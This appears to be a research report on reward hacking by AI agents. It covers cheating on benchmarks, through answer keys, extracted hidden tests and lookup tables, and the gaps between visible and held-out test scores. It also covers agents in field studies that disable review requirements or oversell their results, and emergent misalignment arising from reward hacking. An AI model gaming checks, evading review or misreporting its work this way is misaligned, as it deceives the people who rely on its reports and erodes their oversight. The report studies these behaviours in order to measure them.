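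The problem also occurs outside coding. Claude Opus 4.6 twice searched for and found the answer key to BrowseComp, a test of web research. In one engineering task that Luo and colleagues examined, agents had to reconstruct the joints and links of an industrial robot arm from its 3D parts. Three models each downloaded a ready-made description of the arm from different places, so blocking a single web address would not have stopped them all.

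### Correcting a score for cheating

If an audit has established what share of an agent's passes came from cheating, there is a simple correction:

true solve rate = pass rate × (1 − share of passes gained by cheating)

For the cybersecurity tests by Kouremetis, this correction gives 41.5% × (1 − 0.371) = 26.1%. For the agent that gamed its tests in the hotel example, passing 100 but special-casing 40 of them, it gives 60%, which is right because the agent couldn't fix the bugs behind those 40 tests.

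The correction understates an agent's ability when the agent cheats on tasks it could have done honestly. If 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's passes on SWE-bench Pro came from retrieval, the formula cuts its score from 87.1% to about 32%. But Claude scored 73.0% in the sealed environment, so it was able to write many of the fixes it had looked up.

A fuller version of the formula allows for this. Let P be the pass rate, c the share of passes gained by cheating, and q the share of the gamed tasks that the agent would have solved honestly if it had no shortcut. Then

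honest ability = P(1 − c) + Pcq.

The simple correction sets q to 0 and the raw score sets it to 1, so they give the lowest and highest values that honest ability could have, provided that the audit caught all the cheating and the tests are sound. In Cursor's case, 73.0 = 32.2 + 54.9q, so q is about 0.74. It was much lower for the robot arm. When Luo and colleagues cut off the internet and gave each of the three models three new attempts, only one of the nine attempts succeeded.

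Evaluators cannot measure q from an audit alone. They have to close the shortcut and run the agent again, or at least tell it not to cheat. When Kouremetis strictly warned the agents against cheating, honest solutions rose from 132 to 174, so 26.1% underestimated what the agents could do even on those tests.

The sealed score is usually the better guide to new work. Nobody has published a fix for the leap-year bug in the hotel's private software, so an agent sent to repair it will have to rely on the ability that the sealed test measures. But sealing can also remove resources that a programmer would legitimately use, such as online documentation, and Jain accepts that some tests should leave them available. If the agent will have those resources on the job, the sealed score could be too low.

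The correction can also leave a score too high, because it removes only the cheating that the auditor found and counts every remaining pass as good work. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro V2, a version released after 404 hours of repairs. The researchers confirmed that a fake solution could still pass on 23 of them. One fake solution was a security option that was supposed to reject untrusted input but rejected only the two inputs in the tests. These results show that the tests can be exploited, but not how often agents exploit them.

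### How cheating undid an estimate of task length

Cheating sometimes prevents testers from giving a score at all. METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test for GPT-5.6 Sol had more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a full day.

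GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that the estimate depended mainly on how METR scored those runs, and METR (2026) published three estimates. In one task, the model put concealed code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

| How METR treated the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
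|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

In working time, these estimates range from about a day and a half to nearly seven weeks. They differ so much because each rule rests on a different assumption about what the model would have done without cheating. Scoring the runs as failures sets q to 0, and scoring them as successes sets it to 1. Leaving them out removed all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The upper limit of that interval is more than five years of full-time work.

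METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models. This conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than a direct measurement, and gaming could have inflated the other scores too. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the post, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

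A manager couldn't use these estimates to decide how long the model can be trusted to work alone. Even at the lowest estimate, 11.3 hours, the model would fail half the time.

### Passing only the visible tests

An agent can also inflate its score by doing only as much as the visible tests require, even if it never finds anyone else's answer. *SpecBench*, published in May 2026, is the most thorough attempt to measure this in large programming jobs. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent builds a whole program from a written specification. The smallest program is a parser for a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code in the reference version), and the largest is the core of an operating system (about 110,000 lines).

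Each task has two sets of tests. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the agent can run them as often as it likes. The held-out tests combine the same features, as a real user would. For a database, one visible test might check that the program can join two tables and another that it can group the results. A held-out test would ask it to join two tables, group the results and filter the groups in one query. The agent's specification states that people will use the program this way, so the held-out tests add no new requirements.

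The measure is the difference between the two pass rates. For a finished program c,

Δ(c) = s_val(c) − s_test(c),

where s_val is the share of visible tests that the program passes and s_test is the share of held-out tests. One database passed 100% of its visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones, a gap of 65 points.

Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests, whichever model they used, so those scores were of little use for distinguishing good programs from bad ones. The held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had average gaps of about 43 to 48 points between visible and held-out scores, depending on its method of searching for a better program. These models are now several generations old, and stronger models in the study had smaller gaps, so current agents would probably do better, though even the strongest model tested had some gap.

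In the study, the gap also grew with the size of the job. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, or about 8 points per doubling. The largest gap in any run was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines. Above 25,000 lines, it was 100 points, because a program passed every visible test and no held-out ones.

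The trend is loose, with length accounting for only about a fifth of the variation (R-squared = 0.21). Some short programs had features that interacted in difficult ways, and some long ones divided neatly into independent parts. Length is also correlated with other differences among the 30 tasks, such as language. Most of the short programs are in Python, while all the long ones are in C or Go, which are less forgiving. A team could not use the 27-point figure to predict the gap for its own project. The jump in the worst cases, from 21 points to 100, is harder to dismiss.

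### Gaming or incompetence

*SpecBench* calls its measure the "reward hacking gap", arguing that a program that met the specification would pass both sets of tests. But an agent that wasn't capable enough to meet the specification would leave a gap too.

Most of the evidence suggests that the gaps come from incompetence. When the researchers read a selection of the programs, they found few deliberate exploits like the compiler's lookup table. Far more often, the features didn't work together, as on the database task, or the agent had missed unusual cases. Weaker models also had larger gaps, mainly because they did worse on the held-out tests.

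One experiment came close to separating the two explanations. The researchers expanded the visible set with tests that combined features and left the held-out tests unchanged. On a database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9. The agents could already make the features work together but hadn't done so until a test required it. On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, apparently because the agents couldn't satisfy all the tests at once. On several other tasks, the extra tests made little difference.

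In the database result, the agents worked towards the tests and stopped when the tests passed, even though the specification asked for more. Nothing suggests that they meant to deceive anyone, so this is not quite gaming, but it isn't plain incompetence either. It is roughly what one would expect from training that rewards passing tests, and it would be a problem for anyone who left such an agent alone with a test suite and a specification.

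The process around an agent can also favour gaming. In the compiler task, a search program repeatedly asked the agent for new versions and decided which to keep. The agent once wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the search program rejected it in favour of the lookup table, which did far better on the visible tests. A company runs the same kind of search when it asks five agents to solve the same problem and accepts whichever solution passes the most tests, so if one of the agents has gamed the tests, its solution will tend to be chosen.

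The gap is therefore best treated as a measure of how much the visible tests overstate the quality of the work, whatever the reason. It is much too high to use as an estimate of deliberate gaming.

### Longer tasks leave more unchecked

The gaps in *SpecBench* may grow with task length because the longer tasks have far more code but about the same number of visible tests.

| Length of reference program | Average lines of code | Average visible tests | Visible tests per 1,000 lines |
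|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 5,100 | 53 | 10.4 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13,800 | 66 | 4.8 |
| Over 25,000 lines | 45,600 | 54 | 1.2 |

This choice may explain part of the trend, and a team that wrote more tests as its program grew might see a smaller increase. But it would be hard to keep up, because the number of ways a program can fail grows much faster than the number of tests for single features. A program with 10 features has 45 pairs that might interact badly, and one with 50 has 1,225, before counting groups of three or more.

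Giving an agent more time doesn't reliably close the gap between visible and hidden scores. In *SpecBench*, the worst gaps often grew as the search went on. In an earlier study by the same team, reprinted with the paper, agents tried to speed up small pieces of code for graphics processors. The visible score measured the speed of each piece on its own, and the hidden score measured the speed of a full AI training job that used it. The success rate on the visible measure was 26.4 percentage points higher than on the hidden one after 10 steps, and 57.8 points higher after 100. Some of this gap isn't reward hacking, because speeding up a small part of a large job may not noticeably speed up the whole. Still, the visible score alone would have made the extra 90 steps look more useful than they were.

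Human supervision may narrow the gap between visible and held-out test scores. *SpecBench* also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. The median gap was 55 points for agents that worked alone on the same task under one of the search methods. However, the comparison favours the supervised compiler, because its developers had worked towards a large public collection of compiler tests, and about half of the held-out tests came from that collection.

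The supervised compiler handled valid programs well but often accepted invalid ones, such as a program that defines the same variable twice. The public collection contained only valid programs, so no test had required the compiler to reject anything. The people supervising it also missed this gap. An agent working alone on a long task will probably leave similar gaps, but the person who receives the work will see passing tests.

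Many long jobs have no test suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements and added that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update included longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models were weaker where the work called for judgment. For example, when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result from the research group Epoch AI. On real tasks from Epoch AI's work, none of six models met the group's standard for its own employees, even though two of them lead its index of benchmark scores. These failures need not involve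 gaming, but they do mean that success on machine-checkable work is weak evidence about how a model will do on other work.

Without a test, people have to rely on the agent's own report, which can oversell the results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI found such overselling. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing time to invent a better way of training a model. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recent one by human researchers that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for training time, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

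Both models reported more than they had achieved. When they failed to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Because training is partly random, this makes a useless method look good. If runs of an unchanged method vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will score about 1.5 points above the average. The models' written reasoning shows that they knew the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model in training).

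The write-ups also overstated how original the methods were and barely mentioned the earlier work they drew on. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score with a method based on the human researchers' own, which it had probably seen in training. It did not acknowledge the source. Owen and Bye are unsure how much of this was intentional cheating and how much was confusion. Either way, they had to check every result themselves, which removed much of the benefit of delegating the research.

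Epoch AI's experiment covered only one research problem, but a larger study found the same weakness. *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that researchers examined 135 papers by nine AI agents and found integrity defects in 114 of them (84%). Only three of the agents produced even one paper that passed the integrity review. "Integrity defects" probably covers more than reward hacking, so the 84% is not a cheating rate. The article also notes that checking only the finished manuscript has limits. In Epoch AI's experiment, Fable 5's paper mentioned its repeated runs only in passing and Sol's left them out, so a reader would have needed the experiment records to discover them.

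## What happens in real work, and whether reward hacking is the main obstacle

Agents do game the checks on their work in practice, but the best field study found serious cases in only about 2% of coding sessions. Companies that run agents rarely mention reward hacking when researchers ask what limits deployment. Their main complaint is that agents fail too often and unpredictably. Reward hacking is therefore a secondary obstacle for most deployments today. It matters more in software development, where automated tests and AI reviewers are taking over work from human reviewers.

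### What the field studies found

Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, published the closest thing to a direct field measurement in August 2026. Its researchers examined 8,600 real coding sessions, some from their own work and the rest from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers agreed to share. They used a language model to check each transcript for overselling and for monitor evasion (weakening a test or review without the user's permission), and a second model to generate the opposing case for anything the first marked as severe. They found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions and severe monitor evasion in 1.9%.

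A case was severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. In one severe case, a project's settings required a reviewer's approval before anyone could merge new code into the main version. The agent turned the requirement off, merged its own code, and turned the requirement back on. It told the user only that it was merging. The merge triggered an automatic deployment. In another case, the agent asked the user questions through a broken tool, which returned sixteen empty replies. The agent invented an answer each time and saved these answers in a file of the user's decisions.

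The 1.9% figure is probably too high as a rate of reward hacking across those sessions, because only part of what it counts is reward hacking. One agent added a line to the top of its test files that turned off type checking, which catches a common kind of programming error. Its reasoning shows that it had considered fixing the errors instead, so it was making a check pass without doing the work. But Transluce found that many agents evaded review because they were overeager and judged a change too small to need the full process. The study also counted agents that skipped a check and openly said so.

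However, it may be too low for a company that relies on such checks, because many of the sessions had no review process to evade. Almost half of the severe evasion cases came from one user, possibly because they had given the agents detailed review rules. A company that wants its agents to work alone will usually write more rules of this kind.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 coding sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent had done or corrected it. They found 16,118. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38% of them, misread what the developer wanted in 27%, and misreported its own work in 23%, for instance by saying that an upload had succeeded when the next message showed that it hadn't. An episode could belong to more than one category.

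In about 90% of episodes, the only damage was the developer's wasted effort and lost trust, and just 11 episodes did damage that was hard to reverse. These figures are approximate, because the model that rated the damage agreed with human experts only 64% of the time. The misreporting can't all be attributed to reward hacking either. In nearly half of those episodes the cause was unclear from the log, and some of the agents may have been wrong about their own work.

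The bigger problem is that a study of objections can only count what developers noticed. If an agent special-cases the hotel's leap-year test and the developer accepts the fix, the log looks like that of a successful session. Transluce's method can catch some of these cases because it compares what the agent claimed with what it did. The two studies overlap, since 5,785 of the Tang study's sessions came from SWE-chat. Applying both methods to the same sessions would be a good way to estimate how much developers miss.

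Public complaints have the same weakness. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents from sites such as GitHub and the technology forum Hacker News. A language model labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions and 6.0% as reward hacking. Adding two related labels, metric spoofing and test tampering, would raise the reward hacking share to at most 9.7%.

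The project warns that these reports are unverified. Nobody knows how many sessions they came from, so nobody can calculate a cheating rate from them. They are also a poor guide to which problem is more common, because users will soon notice missing files but may never find out about a special-cased test. The collection does show that reward hacking is not what users complain about most.

### What OpenAI saw in its own traffic

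OpenAI can examine far more conversations than outside researchers. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They found one new kind of misbehaviour, which they called calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) classifies this as a form of reward hacking.

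Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The rate was 11.0 per 100,000 turns (single replies by the model) for GPT-5.2 and 35.2 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI had predicted a rate of 1.7 for GPT-5.4 by using it to replay older conversations and counting the cases. That was about a twentieth of the true rate and the worst of OpenAI's 20 predictions for that model. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the live system. The method would still have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 was released.

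Using a browser to do sums is fairly harmless, but two other categories matter more to someone delegating work. In 259 of every 100,000 turns, GPT-5.4 claimed to have finished a task or answered a question when it hadn't. It misstated or invented tool results in 207 of every 100,000, up from 65 for GPT-5.2. Both would mislead a person who relied on the model's report, though neither is purely reward hacking.

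The rate of 259 in 100,000 is much lower than Transluce's 1.8% partly because it counts turns instead of sessions. If each turn carried the same independent risk, a seven-turn conversation would contain at least one false claim of completion about 1.8% of the time. The two studies define the behaviour differently, so the match is partly luck.

OpenAI's figures also exclude business accounts, software that calls the models directly, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They cover people chatting with a model, but most autonomous work happens elsewhere.

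The same research gives a reason not to apply laboratory cheating rates directly to everyday use. GPT-5.2 reasoned about its oversight in 76% of runs on tests designed to provoke reward hacking, 29% of runs on SWE-bench (an ordinary coding benchmark), and 0.12% of real conversations. An agent that has to get a set of tests to pass is in a situation much more like SWE-bench than like an ordinary conversation, which gives a model little reason to think about a grader.

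### Whether reverted changes would reveal gamed work

If agents often handed in gamed work, we might expect companies to undo more of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has data that could be used to check this, from 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The measure of output was the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code.

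Developers' average output roughly doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

This is good evidence against a sudden flood of broken code, which is all that He and colleagues claim. It is much weaker evidence about gamed work, because people usually reverse a change when something has visibly gone wrong, and a gamed change passes the tests that were supposed to show the fault. The hotel's special-cased fix, for example, would cause no trouble until a guest stayed over a different leap day, in 2028. Much of the AI-written code was also only a few months old when the study ended in April 2026, because the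 share of AI-authored changes had climbed most steeply after November 2025.

Even when someone finds such a fault, they may repair it instead of reversing the original change. A repair by a colleague three months later would not show up in either measure. Bug fixes per developer rose by an estimated 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests as a whole. It is unclear from the study whether developers were clearing old bugs or repairing new ones that AI had introduced.

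The company's review process changed far more than its reversal rate.

| Measure | Early in the study | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |

The number of pull requests had tripled, while the number of people reviewing them had grown by half. By the end, about four in five changes went through without a written comment from a human reviewer. Some of these reviewers may have read the code carefully, but the company was clearly relying much more on automated checks. The company could not tell from its reversal rate whether agents were gaming those checks. It would have learned more by having engineers reread a random sample of the merged changes and look for special cases and weakened tests.

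### Why a small rate can still hold back autonomy

Disguised failures take more work to deal with than admitted ones. In the hotel example, engineers need to review only the 40 bugs that the candid agent reports as unfixed. The gaming agent reports 100 successes, so they have to review all 100, two and a half times as many, to find the same 40 failures.

The rarer disguised failures are, the more checking it takes to find each one. Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks, admits that it failed at 100 and disguises another 20 failures. People can handle the admitted failures by reviewing those 100 tasks, but to find the 20 disguised ones they must check the other 900. A company then has to review nearly everything, accept that 2% of the work has failed without anyone noticing, or find a check that the agent can't game. This is the best argument for treating reward hacking as a serious obstacle,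 because the saving from an autonomous agent comes mainly from not having to check its work.

Small rates also add up when each piece of work builds on the last. If 1.8% of sessions involve severe overselling, a 50-session project has about a 60% chance of including at least one such session. This assumes sessions are independent, which they probably aren't. Tang and colleagues found that after a session with a problem, the next session on the same project had a problem 52% of the time, compared with 34% otherwise. Overselling may cluster in the same way, in which case fewer projects would be affected, but some would be affected repeatedly.

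Close supervision is probably one reason the damage has been so slight. In the small share of episodes where the log showed how the problem ended, developers had to push back in 91% of cases, and agents corrected themselves unprompted in only 3%. Tang and colleagues warn against reading the low damage as a sign that agents are safe, since developers were putting effort into correcting problems as they arose.

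Their comparison of two ways of working supports this. Some developers used agents inside a code editor, where they could follow each change, and others used them from the command line, where they tended to delegate larger tasks. When command-line agents did damage, about 41% of cases affected something outside the code or task at hand, such as the wrong branch of a project or a live website, compared with about 16% in editors. The developers and the agents also differed between the two groups, so the extra delegation may not be the whole cause.

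### Why adoption has grown anyway

Reward hacking has not stopped people from using agents. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, and that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

As users gain experience, they also give agents more freedom. According to Anthropic figures in Blockchain News, new users let Claude Code act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who have used it for 750 sessions do so in over 40%. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that the longest 0.1% of stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, though the median stretch was about 45 seconds.

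In text that appears in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic argues that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can safely handle more autonomy than users give them. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, though only half the time.

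These figures show that reward hacking does not deter most users, but not that their trust is justified. The longest stretches grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that people trusted the tool more as they got used to it. People can also come to trust an agent that oversells its work if nobody notices that it does so.

Another argument is that developers will fix the problem because customers who catch an agent faking its results may well switch to a competitor. Several recent models do cheat less than their predecessors on the same tests, but progress has not been steady. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 as a coding agent for its own staff, the model misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

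The commercial incentive is also strongest for faults that customers can see. In the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, problems became rarer overall between February 2025 and April 2026, but the share involving faulty code shrank while the share involving misreporting and violations of instructions grew. They suggest that training rewards working code and answers that sound complete, because honest reporting is harder to measure. Agents may still misreport less often than they used to, since the total fell. The trend suggests only that developers have had more success reducing faulty code than reducing misreporting.

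### What deployers say is holding them back

The most detailed survey of companies that run agents barely mentions reward hacking. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the builders of 86 deployed or pilot systems and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. When asked for their top priority, 38% chose core technical performance, which includes reliability, while 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance. The paper discusses reliability, evaluation and security as the main challenges and does not list reward hacking among them.

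These teams kept their agents under tight control. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it took fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed had the agent follow a sequence of tasks people had laid out in advance. Only one let its agent explore freely, in a sealed environment with strict automated tests.

An agent in a system like this has little opportunity to game a check. People were the main judges of agents' output in 74% of the systems, and outside coding there is often no quick automatic test for an agent to satisfy. One team whose agent handled insurance approvals learned of the agent's mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays for patients. So the survey shows that reward hacking was not what made these companies cautious. It can't show what would have happened if they had been less cautious, and the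 data come from 2025, when agents were less capable.

Deployers might not recognise reward hacking if they saw it. A gamed check looks like a pass, and if someone finds the fault later, it looks like a bug, so the team will probably record it as a reliability problem. Seven of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed said their tests did not cover enough of the job, so they needed experts to review the output. An agent that special-cases a test exploits poor coverage, but poor coverage also causes plenty of trouble without any gaming.

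*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a newer study, comes closer to identifying reward hacking as a problem. Between February and May 2026, it asked people who build software engineering agents about their difficulties, and unreliable evaluation signals were among the six challenges it found. Reward hacking would produce unreliable signals, but so would flaky tests or a badly chosen benchmark. Fifteen of the 20 people interviewed worked at large technology companies, where staff are more likely than most to know the term "reward hacking". An ordinary business that buys an agent is even less likely to trace a bad result to a check the agent gamed.

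Deployers' silence is therefore good evidence about what limits them now and poor evidence about how often their agents game checks.

### How reward hacking compares with other obstacles

One way to rank the obstacles is to imagine that reward hacking disappeared and ask what companies would do differently.

| Obstacle | Evidence that it limits autonomy now | What would change without reward hacking |
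|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unreliability | Strong: deployers' top concern | Failures would be easier to see, but agents would be no more capable |
| Review capacity | Strong in software development | Teams could trust automated checks with more of the work |
| Reward hacking | Moderate in software development, weak elsewhere | Not applicable |
| Manipulation by outsiders | Depends on what the agent reads and can do | Very little |
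| Liability | Thin, because surveys miss cancelled projects | A little, as companies could document their checks with more confidence |

The first obstacle is ordinary unreliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) divides reliability into four parts: whether an agent behaves consistently, copes with small changes, is appropriately confident, and avoids severe damage when it fails. It reports that overall reliability barely improved over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy improved more. Its examples include a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Neither failure required gaming a test, so a company worried about such failures would limit its agents' autonomy even if they never cheated.

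However, unreliability is less of a problem when an agent reports its failures, because people can let it work alone and deal only with the failures it reports. They can't rely on this when an agent reward hacks, because it may present failed work as successful.

Review capacity comes second, at least in software. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 code reviewers, and 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how closely people read code at 224 organisations that develop AI or run AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024. They also commented less on changes with no trace of AI, at 46% of the early 2024 rate. Fewer comments could mean cleaner code, but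 AI-assisted changes were also typically about 8 percentage points less likely than others to get any human review.

Some developers have responded by handing the reviewing to AI as well. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), between 13% and 23% of respondents, depending on the question, said they had AI write review comments autonomously. A shortage of reviewers would matter much less if companies could trust automated checks, and reward hacking is one of the main reasons they can't. Hiring more reviewers would reduce the harm from reward hacking, but it would use up the savings that made the agent attractive.

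Manipulation by outsiders is harder to rank against reward hacking because the risk depends so much on the agent's job. Pan and colleagues found that 69% of deployed agents retrieved confidential data. The teams they interviewed put correctness ahead of security and relied mostly on restrictions, such as letting an agent read a system but not change it. An attacker who plants instructions in an email will try to trigger the most damaging action available, whereas an agent that games a test usually just produces bad work. One exception is an OpenAI agent that broke into a production database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Manipulation is the more urgent problem for an agent that reads strangers' messages and can make payments, while reward hacking is probably more urgent for one that works only on a company's own code.

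Liability ranks low in the survey, but the survey covers only systems that companies had already deployed or were piloting. It would miss a hospital whose lawyers rejected an agent at the planning stage. In regulated work, liability could well be the main obstacle, and fixing reward hacking would not remove it, since the hospital would still have to answer for the agent's ordinary mistakes.

The ranking also changes as agents improve. Suppose a software team has a capable agent, a large set of tests and too few people to read the results, much like the company that He and colleagues studied. As the agent fails less often, ordinary unreliability becomes a weaker reason to restrict it. But to give the agent more freedom, the team has to rely on the tests and the AI reviewer, so whether the agent games them matters more than almost anything else on the list.

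## Whether gaming a check predicts worse conduct

So far in this report, a gamed check has meant only that some work is worse than it looks. It would matter more if agents that game checks were also more likely to lie, break rules or misuse their access. If the hotel's engineers find that their agent special-cased the leap-year test, they can write a better test, but they also have to decide whether to trust the same agent with guests' payments.

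Whether gaming a check predicts worse conduct depends on why the agent did it. The agent may have learned a narrow trick for awkward tests, in which case its other work could be sound. It may be reward-seeking, meaning that it chooses actions based on what it believes the grader rewards, even when it knows the developer wants something else. A reward-seeking agent behaves well only where it expects good behaviour to score well. Learning to cheat may also have made the agent behave worse in general.

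Experiments have produced models of both worrying kinds, and reward hacking was a main cause of the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, but the most alarming evidence comes from models never released to customers. When an agent games a single test, there is good reason to distrust its other test results, but this is only weak evidence that it would do anything worse.

### How a habit of cheating can spread

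Training a model to do one bad thing can lead it to do others. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a model on examples of ordinary requests answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

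Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues showed in November 2025 that reward hacking can have the same effect. They trained a model with the kind of RL that Anthropic uses on its production models. The model reasoned in writing before answering, and the grader saw only the answer. After training rewarded it for cheating the grader, the model also behaved badly on prompts unlike those in its training. One explanation is that it learned to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task.

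After further training on human ratings, a standard safety step, the model still misbehaved in some contexts. MacDiarmid and colleagues had more success with inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the bad behaviour is allowed. For the hotel bug, the developer would tell the model in the training instructions that any way of getting the tests to pass is acceptable. Training with this method still rewards the cheating, but the model misbehaved much less elsewhere.

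Permission probably helps because it changes what the cheating implies about the model. In a control experiment, researchers trained a model on the same insecure code, but had the user request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. This model did not become broadly misaligned in standard tests. A helpful assistant might write insecure code on request, but it would not slip that code to an unsuspecting user. The misalignment therefore seems to come more from acting against the user's wishes than from writing insecure code. If that also holds for deployed agents, special-casing a test is more worrying when the instructions forbade it.

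These remedies leave what Dubiński and colleagues call conditional misalignment. Their models behaved well in standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the bad training examples. The first three rows below are for GPT-4o and the last is for GPT-4.1.

| Bad training examples | Attempted remedy | Misaligned answers to ordinary prompts | Misaligned answers to prompts resembling the training |
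|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous fish recipes | Mixing in four times as many safe recipes | 0% | 8.7% on a question about a fishing trip |
| Insecure code | Mixing in four times as many harmless chats | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code | Training afterwards on 10,000 harmless chats | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code | Having the user ask for it for a legitimate purpose | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The cues were innocuous. In the second and third rows, the prompt only asked the model to format its answer as Python code. A developer who tested these models only in ordinary conversation would have missed nearly all the misbehaviour. The third row is more encouraging because enough good training afterwards removed almost all the misbehaviour, though the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

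With inoculation, the prompt that permits a behavior during training can later trigger it. In one test, training examples taught GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona of Hitler when a question used a particular format. Without inoculation, it gave its name as Hitler in 31% of replies to such questions. Most of the inoculated models rarely or never did so, but when the researchers restored the inoculation prompt ("When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character"), they did so in nearly every reply. An instruction with the opposite meaning also triggered the persona in some of the models.

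Later work confirms the weakness. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) notes that a close paraphrase of the inoculation prompt can be enough to bring back the misconduct. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a newer version of the method, which marks the bad behaviour with an invented word. Every cue containing the word raised misalignment, often even when the cue was negated.

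For a coding agent inoculated against reward hacking, the cue might be an ordinary instruction such as "just get the tests to pass". The experiments do not show that this happens in any released model. Dubiński and colleagues trained their models on fixed examples instead of with RL, and mainly measured the models' answers to a few odd questions rather than their use of tools. The effect was also weaker when the training was more like Anthropic's. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers, as a model does in RL, it gave misaligned answers about 12% of the time with the exact inoculation prompt and never with similar prompts. When it learned from another model's answers, the rate with the exact prompt was 22%.

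### Testing motive by changing what a model believes

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model pursuing a high score and a model trying to do the job behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Researchers from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research distinguish the two by changing what a model believes about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changes too (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*).

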